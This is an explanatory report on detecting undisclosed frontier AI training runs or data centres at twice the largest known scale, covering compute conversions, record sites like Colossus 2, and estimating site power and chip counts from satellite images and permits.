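# Detecting an undisclosed AI training run or cluster at twice the largest known scale

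## What the tripwire claims and the quantities it uses

Companies train the largest artificial-intelligence models in data centres, industrial buildings full of specialised chips. The biggest of these sites can draw more power than San Diego does on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps such sites from public evidence. An outsider can photograph the buildings from orbit, read the permits and add up chip sales, but the owner does not have to disclose what the chips compute. One way to act on this partial knowledge is to set a tripwire, a rule fixed in advance that starts an inquiry when a measured quantity passes a stated level. Here the level is twice the largest publicly known training run or computing site, and the rule applies only if no released model accounts for the computation.

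Suppose an analyst buys satellite images and finds a site with enough cooling equipment for twice the computing capacity of any site on record. It has been running for most of a year. Its owner hasn't said what it is for, and no model on the market seems to have needed that much computing. Somebody may be training a model in private, or a cloud company may have built the capacity for its customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a smaller surprise of this kind, in which staff looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

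AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) uses companies' incentives to explain why undisclosed AI development matters. A company whose internal model speeds up its own research has good reason to keep that model secret and build a lead that outsiders can't see. Internal models are also the first to acquire skills in areas such as cyberattack and bioweapon design, when no outside auditor can examine them. The commentary focuses more on motives than on known cases, but it does include one. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model with gold-medal-level results in a leading mathematics competition and no plan to release it for months.

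The proposal to watch the computation instead of the model is older. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers competing companies or countries that might all prefer to test more carefully but cannot check whether the others do. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which leave a physical trail. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that one nuclear inspection system, which concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. An outside tripwire would address the same gap, since it needs no declaration and no right of entry. However, it delivers much less than Shavit's scheme, because it ends with a question to the owner instead of an inspector examining a chip.

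### Two triggers

An outsider may get an estimate for a training run or for a site, but seldom both, so the rule needs two forms. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides what a treaty would have to detect into unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres.

- The run trigger goes off when the total computation of one training run appears to be at least twice that of the largest known run, and there is no matching release.
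- The cluster trigger goes off when the computing capacity of one site appears to be at least twice that of the largest known site, and there is no matching release.

A matching release is a publicly available model that plausibly accounts for the observed computation. Unlike treaty limits, the tripwire level changes whenever the largest known scale changes, and exceeding it breaks no law.

Either trigger can go off without the other. A company can double the record for runs without building a new site if it keeps its existing chips on one run for twice as long as usual. Opening a giant site to serve chatbot users can set off the cluster trigger even if no new training run exists. This would be a false alarm, meaning an alarm with no undisclosed run behind it. A miss is an undisclosed run that raises no alarm.

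The two triggers also differ in how well they provide the "early and reliable warning signs" that Wasil and colleagues want. A site gives the earlier warning because it is visible during construction, but it shows only that a run could happen there. A run's total computation is a more reliable sign because it is much closer to what people worry about, but it comes later because the total keeps growing until the run ends.

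The cluster trigger needs two more conditions. It must count only operating capacity, because public plans would otherwise set it off immediately. Epoch AI, for example, expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach more than three times the current record in 2028. The trigger also needs a waiting period after a site opens, because a missing release is uninformative until there has been time for a training run and the months of internal testing that usually follow.

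### What the chips are doing

The models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets or changes those numbers. In the first stage of training a language model, the chips run text through the network, compare its predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjust the parameters slightly. They repeat this for weeks or months.

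Reinforcement learning is also training, so a run's total computation has to include it, whatever its share. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and an update to the parameters makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that refinements of this kind typically take much less computation than the first stage. That may no longer be true. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific assessment, improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, though this doesn't establish how many chips that work takes.

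Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but the answers add up, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI computation already went to inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many developers now use extra computation during inference to get better results, which adds to demand. Developers also use inference internally, to write training code and generate synthetic data for the next model. A site can therefore run continuously without training a model.

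Training and inference are easy to distinguish by definition but harder to distinguish in practice. During reinforcement learning, the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored, so part of a training run consists of the same operations as inference.

Data centres and clusters also differ. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings that house AI hardware, stand near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings need not share a network. A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one job. Large-scale training needs a cluster because the chips must keep exchanging updates. One data centre can hold several separate clusters, and Sastry and colleagues allow for a cluster whose parts are far apart. Because satellites photograph data centres, the cluster trigger is based on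 a measurement of a data centre, and the observer still has to show that the chips inside can work together.

### Conversions

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one elementary piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP counts a total and FLOP/s gives a rate, as with litres and litres per second. The total for a training run is:

Run FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

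Utilization is the share of the chips' peak rate that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data and for each other. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, roughly the 8-bit rate of Nvidia's H100, would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 10 million seconds (about 116 days) at 50% utilization. The 50% figure is chosen for easy arithmetic. At 25%, the same chips would do half the work in the same time, so a wrong guess about utilization can by itself double or halve the estimate. Shavit assumes full utilization, which is a cautious choice for an inspector who wants to know the most that a set of chips could have done, but it overestimates what they actually did.

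Sites contain different kinds of chip, and the H100-equivalent, or H100e, puts them on one scale:

H100e = total peak 8-bit FLOP/s ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A site's size in H100e is its total operations per second divided by the peak 8-bit rate of one H100. A site with 50,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, would have 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second in March 2026, or 254,674 H100e. The six digits come from the division and don't reflect the precision of the estimate.

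"8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Shorter numbers make arithmetic faster, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8 bits. Shavit's table lists the same H100 at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s because he counts 16-bit operations. Nvidia's data sheet lists it at 3.958 × 10¹⁵ because that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and that, as far as Epoch AI knows, frontier training does not use. Even a count of chips can be ambiguous, because Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors. Each of these differences can easily cause an error of about a factor of two, which is enough to set off the alarm.

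Electricity comes in two measures:

Facility power = IT power × overhead

IT power is the peak electrical power of the servers, storage and network equipment. Facility power is IT power multiplied by an overhead that covers cooling, lighting and the like. Epoch AI's default overhead is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The Abilene entry lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW for the facility, which matches an overhead of 1.4. An observer who compares a new site's facility power from a permit with another site's IT power from a database will overstate the new site's relative size by 20 to 40%.

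Epoch AI estimates a cluster's IT power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, and then by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, so 100,000 H100s need about 145 MW of IT power. Observers often have to estimate the number of chips from the power instead, which depends on guessing the right chip. Newer chips do more computation per watt, which is partly why the largest site by power (Amazon's New Carlisle) is not the largest by computing capacity (SpaceXAI's Colossus 2). The cluster trigger uses computing capacity, so twice the power is a strong hint that a cluster meets it, but not proof.

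### Five premises

An alarm points to an undisclosed training run only if five things hold.

1. The largest known scale is really known. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The missing part is probably mostly small sites, since big ones attract attention. But if a larger site is already running somewhere off the list, the level is too low, and a site that passes it may be nothing special.

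2. An outsider can measure a new site or run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips in preference to data centres, partly because the worrying data centres may escape detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a steady 10 MW load could equally be a factory or a large hospital campus. These objections have most force for small sites, and no hospital draws two thousand megawatts. What survives is the possibility of splitting: a developer who spreads one run over many ordinary sites never sets off the cluster trigger. Runs are also harder to measure than sites, because neither utilization nor the length of a run shows up in a photograph.

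3. The measured capacity serves one training run. This looks like the weakest of the five. Epoch AI cautions that a data centre can run many jobs at once or have several users, and that the rental arrangements are often secret. The exchange of updates between chips would settle the matter, but *How to Catch a GPU* notes that this traffic stays on the internal network. There is some hope for an observer with a meter on the supply line, since *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that training in which the chips work in step leaves a regular rhythm in a site's power draw.

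4. A run of that size would normally lead to a public release or report. Otherwise the missing model tells the observer nothing. AI Frontiers expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, and thinks some important systems may never come out. That is awkward for the tripwire. The more common private models become, the more there is to find and the less a missing release proves.

5. A factor of two exceeds measurement error and ordinary growth. Epoch AI puts its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and it finds that the record for site capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A record that is seven months out of date could therefore set off the alarm with no help from anybody's secret project. Shavit's scheme has a factor of two as well: he calls a run large above some threshold H but promises to catch it only from 2H. His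 main reason concerns inspections. A snapshot of the model from the first H FLOP incriminates nobody, because the developer could have stopped there. An outsider has no snapshots, so that reasoning doesn't transfer. Shavit's other remark does: models improve slowly with added computation, so missing an excess of less than two times may not matter much.

The two triggers depend on these premises in different ways. An observer can measure a site's size correctly and still get a false alarm from the cluster trigger if the chips are all serving customers. The run trigger's formula uses the number of chips on a single run, so an observer who cannot tell how a site divides its work cannot calculate a run total to compare with the record.

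## The largest known data centre and the largest known training run

Each trigger is set at twice the known record, so any error in the record carries over to the trigger. The record for data centres is fairly reliable, but the one for training runs is not, because the best public figure dates from 2025 and newer models have probably passed it.

### The record site

The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In its latest list, Epoch AI puts it at about 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 MW of IT power, more than any other site on either measure. As recently as November 2026, Epoch AI put it at 1,112,000 H100e and 946 MW, less power than Amazon's New Carlisle site.

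That one update raised the cluster trigger from 2.2 million H100e to 2.95 million. The difference is nearly as large as Meta's whole Prometheus site. A new site of 2.5 million H100e would have exceeded the trigger before the update but not after it, so the rule has to specify which edition of the record it uses.

The figure for Colossus 2 is better supported than most. SpaceXAI gave chip counts in its IPO filing, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* checks them against the cooling and power equipment visible in satellite images. The first 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors are equivalent to 278,000 H100e, or about 2.5 each. But the filing's counts total roughly 1.1 million H100e, so they don't cover the latest increase.

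The record for the largest known data centre doesn't last long. Epoch AI fitted a trend to only ten record observations since August 2024 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data within its error margins 1,000 times, most fits gave growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difference implies that computation per watt at record sites rises by about 40% a year. On trend, an observer who waited for power to double would notice the doubling of computing capacity three months late.

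### What "known" covers

Epoch AI estimates its coverage at 46% by comparing the chips at the sites it has found with the chips that manufacturers have sold. Coverage has risen quickly. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated it at about 15%, based on 13 American sites. By the end of March 2026, Epoch AI had located 5.2 million H100e out of 20.2 million sold, or 26%.

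The coverage figure alone leaves ample room for an undisclosed data centre larger than any known one. The 99 listed sites have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. If that is 46% of the total, and the unlisted chips need about as much power for the same computation, then roughly 18 GW is unlisted, enough for more than a dozen sites the size of Colossus 2. Even if the true share is 79%, the top of Epoch AI's interval, about 4 GW would be unlisted, enough for three such sites.

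There are practical reasons to think that no such site exists. Epoch AI looks for large sites first, and usually includes an American site only if it will have at least about 100 MW of IT power at full size. It also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, so some of the missing capacity is in older sites. Large sites are also hard to keep secret. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and a project that expensive involves lenders, contractors and a power company, and usually attracts local newspaper coverage. Between September 2026 and the latest list, the number of sites rose from 86 to 99, and Colossus 2 remained the largest. Thirteen additions are a small sample, but they are consistent with the missing sites being mostly smaller ones.

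Coverage is weakest outside the United States. Epoch AI acknowledges that its search favours the United States, that it may have missed a large foreign facility, and that its history of records probably lacks at least one entry. Details can also be missing for the sites it does list. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia was recently the fifth-largest site in the world by power, but Epoch AI's June data did not identify the owner or the user of its chips. Premise 1 requires only a site's size, so these gaps don't affect it once the site is on the list.

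A site's listed size can also change. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, records OpenAI's Abilene site increasing from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e on 28 October 2026 and to 1,019,000 on 1 November. Epoch AI labels the first change a revision and the second construction progress. An observer comparing the figures from before and after both changes would have seen the site's listed size double in five days. Revisions can also lower a figure, as on 6 November, when Huawei's Wuhu site in China fell from 97,000 H100e to 53,000.

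The largest cluster may also be bigger than the largest site, because a cluster can join several sites. Epoch AI calls this uncommon, but developers have already done it at a smaller scale than the record. Project Rainier, the Amazon system that Anthropic uses, may be a bigger case. In *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, Albergotti (October 2025) described it as one cluster across three states, with a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts nearly 500,000 of these chips as 300,000 H100e, so a million would be about 600,000 H100e. The largest single site at the time had about 370,000. It is unclear whether all million chips ever worked on the same training run, but if they could, the largest known cluster was about 1.6 times the size of the largest known site.

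### The record run

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the run trigger would be met at 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4 already held the record at this figure in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

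Even this number is uncertain. Transformer's late-2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls the claim dubious and adds that other estimates are closer to 10²⁶. Epoch AI's figure falls between the two. If the 10²⁷ figure were right, a run at the trigger level would only match the largest run so far.

The larger problem is that the recorded largest run hasn't changed while models have advanced. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four to six times). One year of that growth after September 2025 would put the largest run at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well above the trigger level. But the trend may not have held. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he didn't expect a new 10²⁷ FLOP run before 2027, although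 he meant only pre-training, the first stage of training, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. Epoch AI may also not have updated the entry, since the same summary page still lists New Carlisle as the largest site.

Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate for a closed model (one whose developer keeps its details private) from 2026, but there are two partial estimates.

- **Claude Mythos.** *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of this Anthropic model, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculates that it took around 10²⁷ FLOP. His starting point is how much computing Anthropic has overall. That is a reasonable way to guess, but it assumes an answer to the question that an outside observer most wants to settle, namely how much of a company's capacity went into one run.
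- **GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called this the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip that Nvidia sells), according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. A chip count gives no total without the length of the run and the utilization. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which concerns the training data, does settle one thing: Astra isn't a modification of an earlier model, so none of its computation belongs to a previous run.

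Estimates of training compute for older closed models can span a wide range. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels the figure "Speculative". Based on the model's likely size relative to its predecessors and competitors, it estimates a fourfold range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers could narrow such a range with a one-sentence disclosure, and occasionally they do. Willison (2025) posted a note in which Anthropic says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

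Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains that its database includes only models that somebody has announced, and considers it likely that the largest models at any given time are among them. That assumption is sensible for a history of published AI, but it is circular for the tripwire, because the observer is looking for a large unannounced run. A few unannounced runs could be enough to hide the true record, since the median number of notable models per year with more than a tenth of the largest run's computation has historically been three.

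Premise 1 therefore fails for training runs, at least at the precision needed for a factor-of-two threshold. This makes the run trigger too sensitive. A competitor's next ordinary model could pass 10²⁷ FLOP and activate the trigger months before its release, even though one or more models already on sale may have used as much compute.

### What it takes to double the record

Suppose that every chip at Colossus 2 worked on one run, at 35% utilization and with 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 16-bit operations at half its 8-bit rate, so the site would deliver:

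1,475,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2) × 0.35 ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

At that rate, 10²⁷ FLOP takes 23 days. With the earlier estimate of 1,112,000 H100e, it takes 30 days. The 35% is an assumption, and at 50% the 23 days would fall to 16. In practice a run would take longer, because SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes programming tools.

Running the calculation backwards is more useful. If the developer can wait 100 days, the run needs:

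10²⁷ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.35 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 334,000 H100e

Doubling the largest known training run in a hundred days would take a cluster less than a quarter the size of Colossus 2, drawing about 280 MW of IT power with similar chips. A hundred days is not unusually long, since training GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days. Doubling the record therefore doesn't require the largest site, and each of the five largest sites has more than twice the capacity needed.

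| Site | H100e | IT power (MW) | Days to 10²⁷ FLOP, 16-bit | Days to 10²⁷ FLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 23 | 11 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 | 33 | 16 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 | 41 | 20 |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 676 | 43 | 22 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 | 43 | 22 |

The capacity and power figures come from Epoch AI, and the numbers of days are calculated from the assumptions above. All five sites were open, public and below the cluster trigger's threshold, so a secret run at twice the record could take place in any of them without setting off the trigger.

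The last column shows that the run takes half as long if it uses 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization. An observer usually estimates total compute from the number of chips and days, and assuming 8-bit instead of 16-bit doubles that estimate. For example, 167,000 H100e running for 100 days perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit, which equals Grok 4's total, or 10²⁷ in 8-bit, which reaches the trigger of twice the largest known run. Photographs can't show which precision was used, so the estimate is uncertain by the same factor of two that defines the trigger.

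Epoch AI uses both conventions. H100e is an 8-bit measure, but Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, counted 16-bit operations to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4, and found that Fairwater Atlanta, then the largest site, could do 23 runs of that size each month. Comparing a record computed one way with a suspected run computed the other way is misleading. The safest practice is probably to calculate both totals for the suspected run and treat the alarm as firm only if the 16-bit total passes the level. The drawback is that some real 8-bit runs between one and two times the level would get only a provisional alarm.

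If GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips count for 2.5 H100e each and ran for 90 days at 35% utilization, its training run used about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit or 1.4 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit. The run length is a guess based on GPT-4, and the chip count is a minimum, since Brockman said "more than" 100,000. Still, both totals are above Grok 4's, and the second is nearly three times as large. An observer setting the run trigger today would do better to double a provisional record of around 10²⁷ FLOP, giving a trigger of around 2 × 10²⁷, than to double the official figure. The higher trigger would miss some additional runs, but the observer would not have to investigate every new flagship model.

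### Whether the largest run is the one to watch

The tripwire treats total computation as a sign of how capable a model is, with good reason. For most of the past decade, models improved so regularly with more training computation that researchers described the pattern with formulas, known as scaling laws. Epoch AI still calls training computation a useful proxy for capability, citing its link to scores on standard tests. Outsiders can also estimate computation before a model exists, whereas they can't test the model until its developer releases it.

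The best evidence against the proxy is GPT-5. Each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. OpenAI had learned to get large improvements from post-training (reinforcement learning and other refinement after pre-training) at a fraction of the cost. Scaling up post-training further would have taken time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and didn't want to wait. It was also short of chips for a larger pre-training run.

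Training compute also looks like a poor proxy for capability in comparisons between companies. You's impression was that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, was not much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that xAI had tried to use money to make up for other companies' better algorithms.

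The disagreement is partly about what to count. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run of each model. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. A company's total use of computing may therefore track its progress better than its largest run does, but that total is spread over many jobs and sites, and neither trigger measures it.

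GPT-5 may also have been an exception. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to use more computation well in post-training, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5. Brockman's chip count fits that prediction, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

Training computation seems most reliable as a proxy for capability when comparing models that one developer trained with similar methods, and least reliable when somebody has just found a method that needs less computation. A secret project is quite likely to involve such a method, since a company would want to keep it to itself. An alarm would still be worth following up, because few developers use that much computation without good reason. The absence of an alarm would be much less informative. The run trigger would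 not have gone off at any point while OpenAI was training GPT-5, its most capable model up to then.

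## Measuring a site from satellite images and permits

An outside observer can usually estimate the power of a large AI data centre to within a factor of 1.4, so premise 2 holds reasonably well for buildings. Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment is so bulky that it usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling is a useful clue to power, which can then be used to estimate computing capacity. The main sources of error are mistaking one kind of cooling for another and not knowing which chips are inside, because photographs don't show them.

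### Finding a site and recognising it

The search usually starts with a written source. Epoch AI collects leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and commercial databases, then looks for the site in satellite images. After The New York Times alerted it to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, its staff scanned images of Madison County and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for finding data centres from scratch. A site that nobody has written about would therefore be harder to find than to measure.

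Warehouses and factories can look much like data centres from above. Epoch AI distinguishes them by three features that occur together:

- **Cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators:** plain rectangular units in a row beside the building, usually diesel-powered.
- **A substation:** in the United States, typically a grey slab with electrical equipment and cables on it.

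A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Identifying features vary between countries. For example, Chinese substations are often indoors, and hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also enclose theirs.

Satellite images cost little compared with the sites they show. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten metres per pixel, which is enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Counting cooling fans requires about 30 centimetres per pixel or finer. Commercial suppliers charge roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on area and resolution.

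Permits can also be used to estimate a site's size. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for backup diesel generators, because these pollute the air, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often install enough backup for the whole site at peak load, so the generators' combined power roughly indicates the site's size. However, Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

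An owner may also build something different from what the permits allow. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis, although the authorities had offered permits for only 15. An observer relying on the permits alone would have missed more than half of the turbines.

### From fans to megawatts

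The next step is to identify the type of cooling from the number and size of the fans. A cooling tower, which releases heat by evaporating water, has a few large fans, while an air-cooled chiller, which blows air over a coil of refrigerant, has many small ones. Each chiller at OpenAI's Abilene site has 24 fans.

To turn fans into cooling capacity, Epoch AI took manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others. The inputs are all visible from above: the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Towers and chillers have separate formulas. The rest is arithmetic:

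Cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1, because the equipment also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting.

The first of these steps worked very well at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From those measurements the formula gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document separately gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so:

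144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%.

Estimating IT power from cooling capacity is much less certain at the same site. Google's sites typically have a facility overhead of 1.2, and the cooling overhead should lie between 1 and 1.2, which would put the building's IT power between 175 and 210 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building. The towers apparently have far more capacity than the computers need, possibly because they include spare units for breakdowns or very hot days. An observer can confirm from the permit how much heat the towers could remove, but not how much the chips produce. Assuming that the towers run at full capacity would have led an observer to overestimate the building's IT power by more than a factor of two.

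### From megawatts to chips

Because the chips can't be seen, Epoch AI usually infers their type from who owns the site and when it began operating. It keeps a record of which companies own which chips, and assumes that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of TPUs, Google's own chips. For a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200.

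With the type settled, the number of chips follows from the power:

Chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

These overheads cover the rest of the server and the other computing equipment. For chips that Nvidia doesn't make, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. If each chip drew 1 kW, for example, it would need 1.74 kW of IT power, and a 79 MW building could hold about 45,000 of them. The number and speed of the chips then give the site's size in H100e.

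An estimate of a site's computing capacity can depend more on the assumed chips than on the measured power. The three finished buildings in Omaha have the same estimated IT power, but Epoch AI credits the first, which opened in April 2024, with 40,000 H100e, and the third, which it believes opened around June 2026, with 111,000. Newer chips account for the whole difference. Assuming that the third building had the same chips as the first would underestimate its capacity by a factor of 2.8. Inferring the chips from a building's age can also lead to errors, since a company might put old chips in a new building or replace the chips in an old one, with little visible change outside.

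According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research computing and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to extract from satellite images. Their objection about power now looks too pessimistic for large sites. Their objection about chip type still stands, because identifying the type depends on ownership records and company statements, and sharper images can't correct errors in those.

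### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI's estimate of a site's IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, that is a range of about 710 to 1,400 MW. The range does not include any error about the chips.

The evidence for this accuracy is encouraging but limited. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were almost exact in both. Elsewhere it has compared the formula's results with other estimates, such as those derived from a known number of chips, and the results ranged from 77% to 118% of those estimates. The errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI adjusted the formula partly to fit these comparisons. We therefore can't infer from this range how accurate the formula would be for an observer measuring a new site.

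Based on manufacturers' specifications, Epoch AI says that actual cooling capacity can be between half and twice what the formula predicts, depending on the fan speed the operator chooses. It hasn't seen errors that large in the cases it could check.

An estimate of a site's power is more convincing when several sources support it. Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power for Abilene, some from direct reports and others from the cooling equipment or the chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Comparing the six would probably have revealed a large error in any one of them.

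The Federation of American Scientists describes a case where the method worked less well, the first Colossus site. Estimates from its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. The substations allowed a better estimate. The local utility had marked one on a satellite image with a planned capacity of 150 MW, and another of about the same size appeared later. An observer could infer a second 150 MW, which the utility did plan to deliver. The study's author had helped to analyse images for Epoch AI's database, so this isn't a fully independent test of the method.

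### When the cooling misleads or can't be seen

Epoch AI made a much larger mistake at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. It used its formula for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, more than the IT power of all of Colossus 2 today. The fan count was correct, but the units were air-cooled condensers, which need more fan area than cooling towers to remove the same heat.

The 1.5 GW figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, which revealed the mistake. Comparing a power estimate with the building's size is easy, and an observer should do it before raising an alarm. Otherwise, a careful count combined with the wrong formula could lead them to report a record-breaking site.

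The method fails in a different way at standard Amazon data centres, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI says its cooling formula doesn't cover these buildings, though one of them can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. This is a serious gap because New Carlisle, one of the largest sites in the world, is this kind of site. Epoch AI bases its estimate of 1,037 MW there on satellite images, regulatory filings, chip efficiency and reporting by others. The estimate would be much weaker if there were fewer filings or less reporting.

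Epoch AI expects buildings without external cooling to become less practical as companies pack more power into the same space. That seems plausible, but Amazon has kept using them so far, and Epoch AI projects that Amazon's New Carlisle site will reach 1,925 MW in early 2028. For now, the absence of fans doesn't show that a large building contains few chips.

### A site in China

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how the method works where American permits aren't available. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e. In a November 2026 report for Epoch AI, Ben Cottier put its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, but the later increase at Colossus 2 lowers the share to about 5.5%.

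Photographs of the site showed construction starting in three zones at once, but only two later had enough cooling for AI chips, so Epoch AI could exclude the third. It could also tell which buildings were running. A spinning fan leaves coloured streaks on some satellite images because the camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026, water vapour appeared above the cooling towers of Building 1 but not above those of Building 4, where a crane was still at work. Epoch AI didn't count Building 4 as operational until May, when it saw fans turning and cars parked in front.

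The chips are harder to identify than the power is to measure. Epoch AI believes that Horinger uses two of Huawei's Ascend models, which works out at about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which uses Nvidia chips, has about 1,180. An observer who measured Horinger's power correctly but assumed it used the same chips as Colossus 2 would have estimated 200,000 H100e, two and a half times too high.

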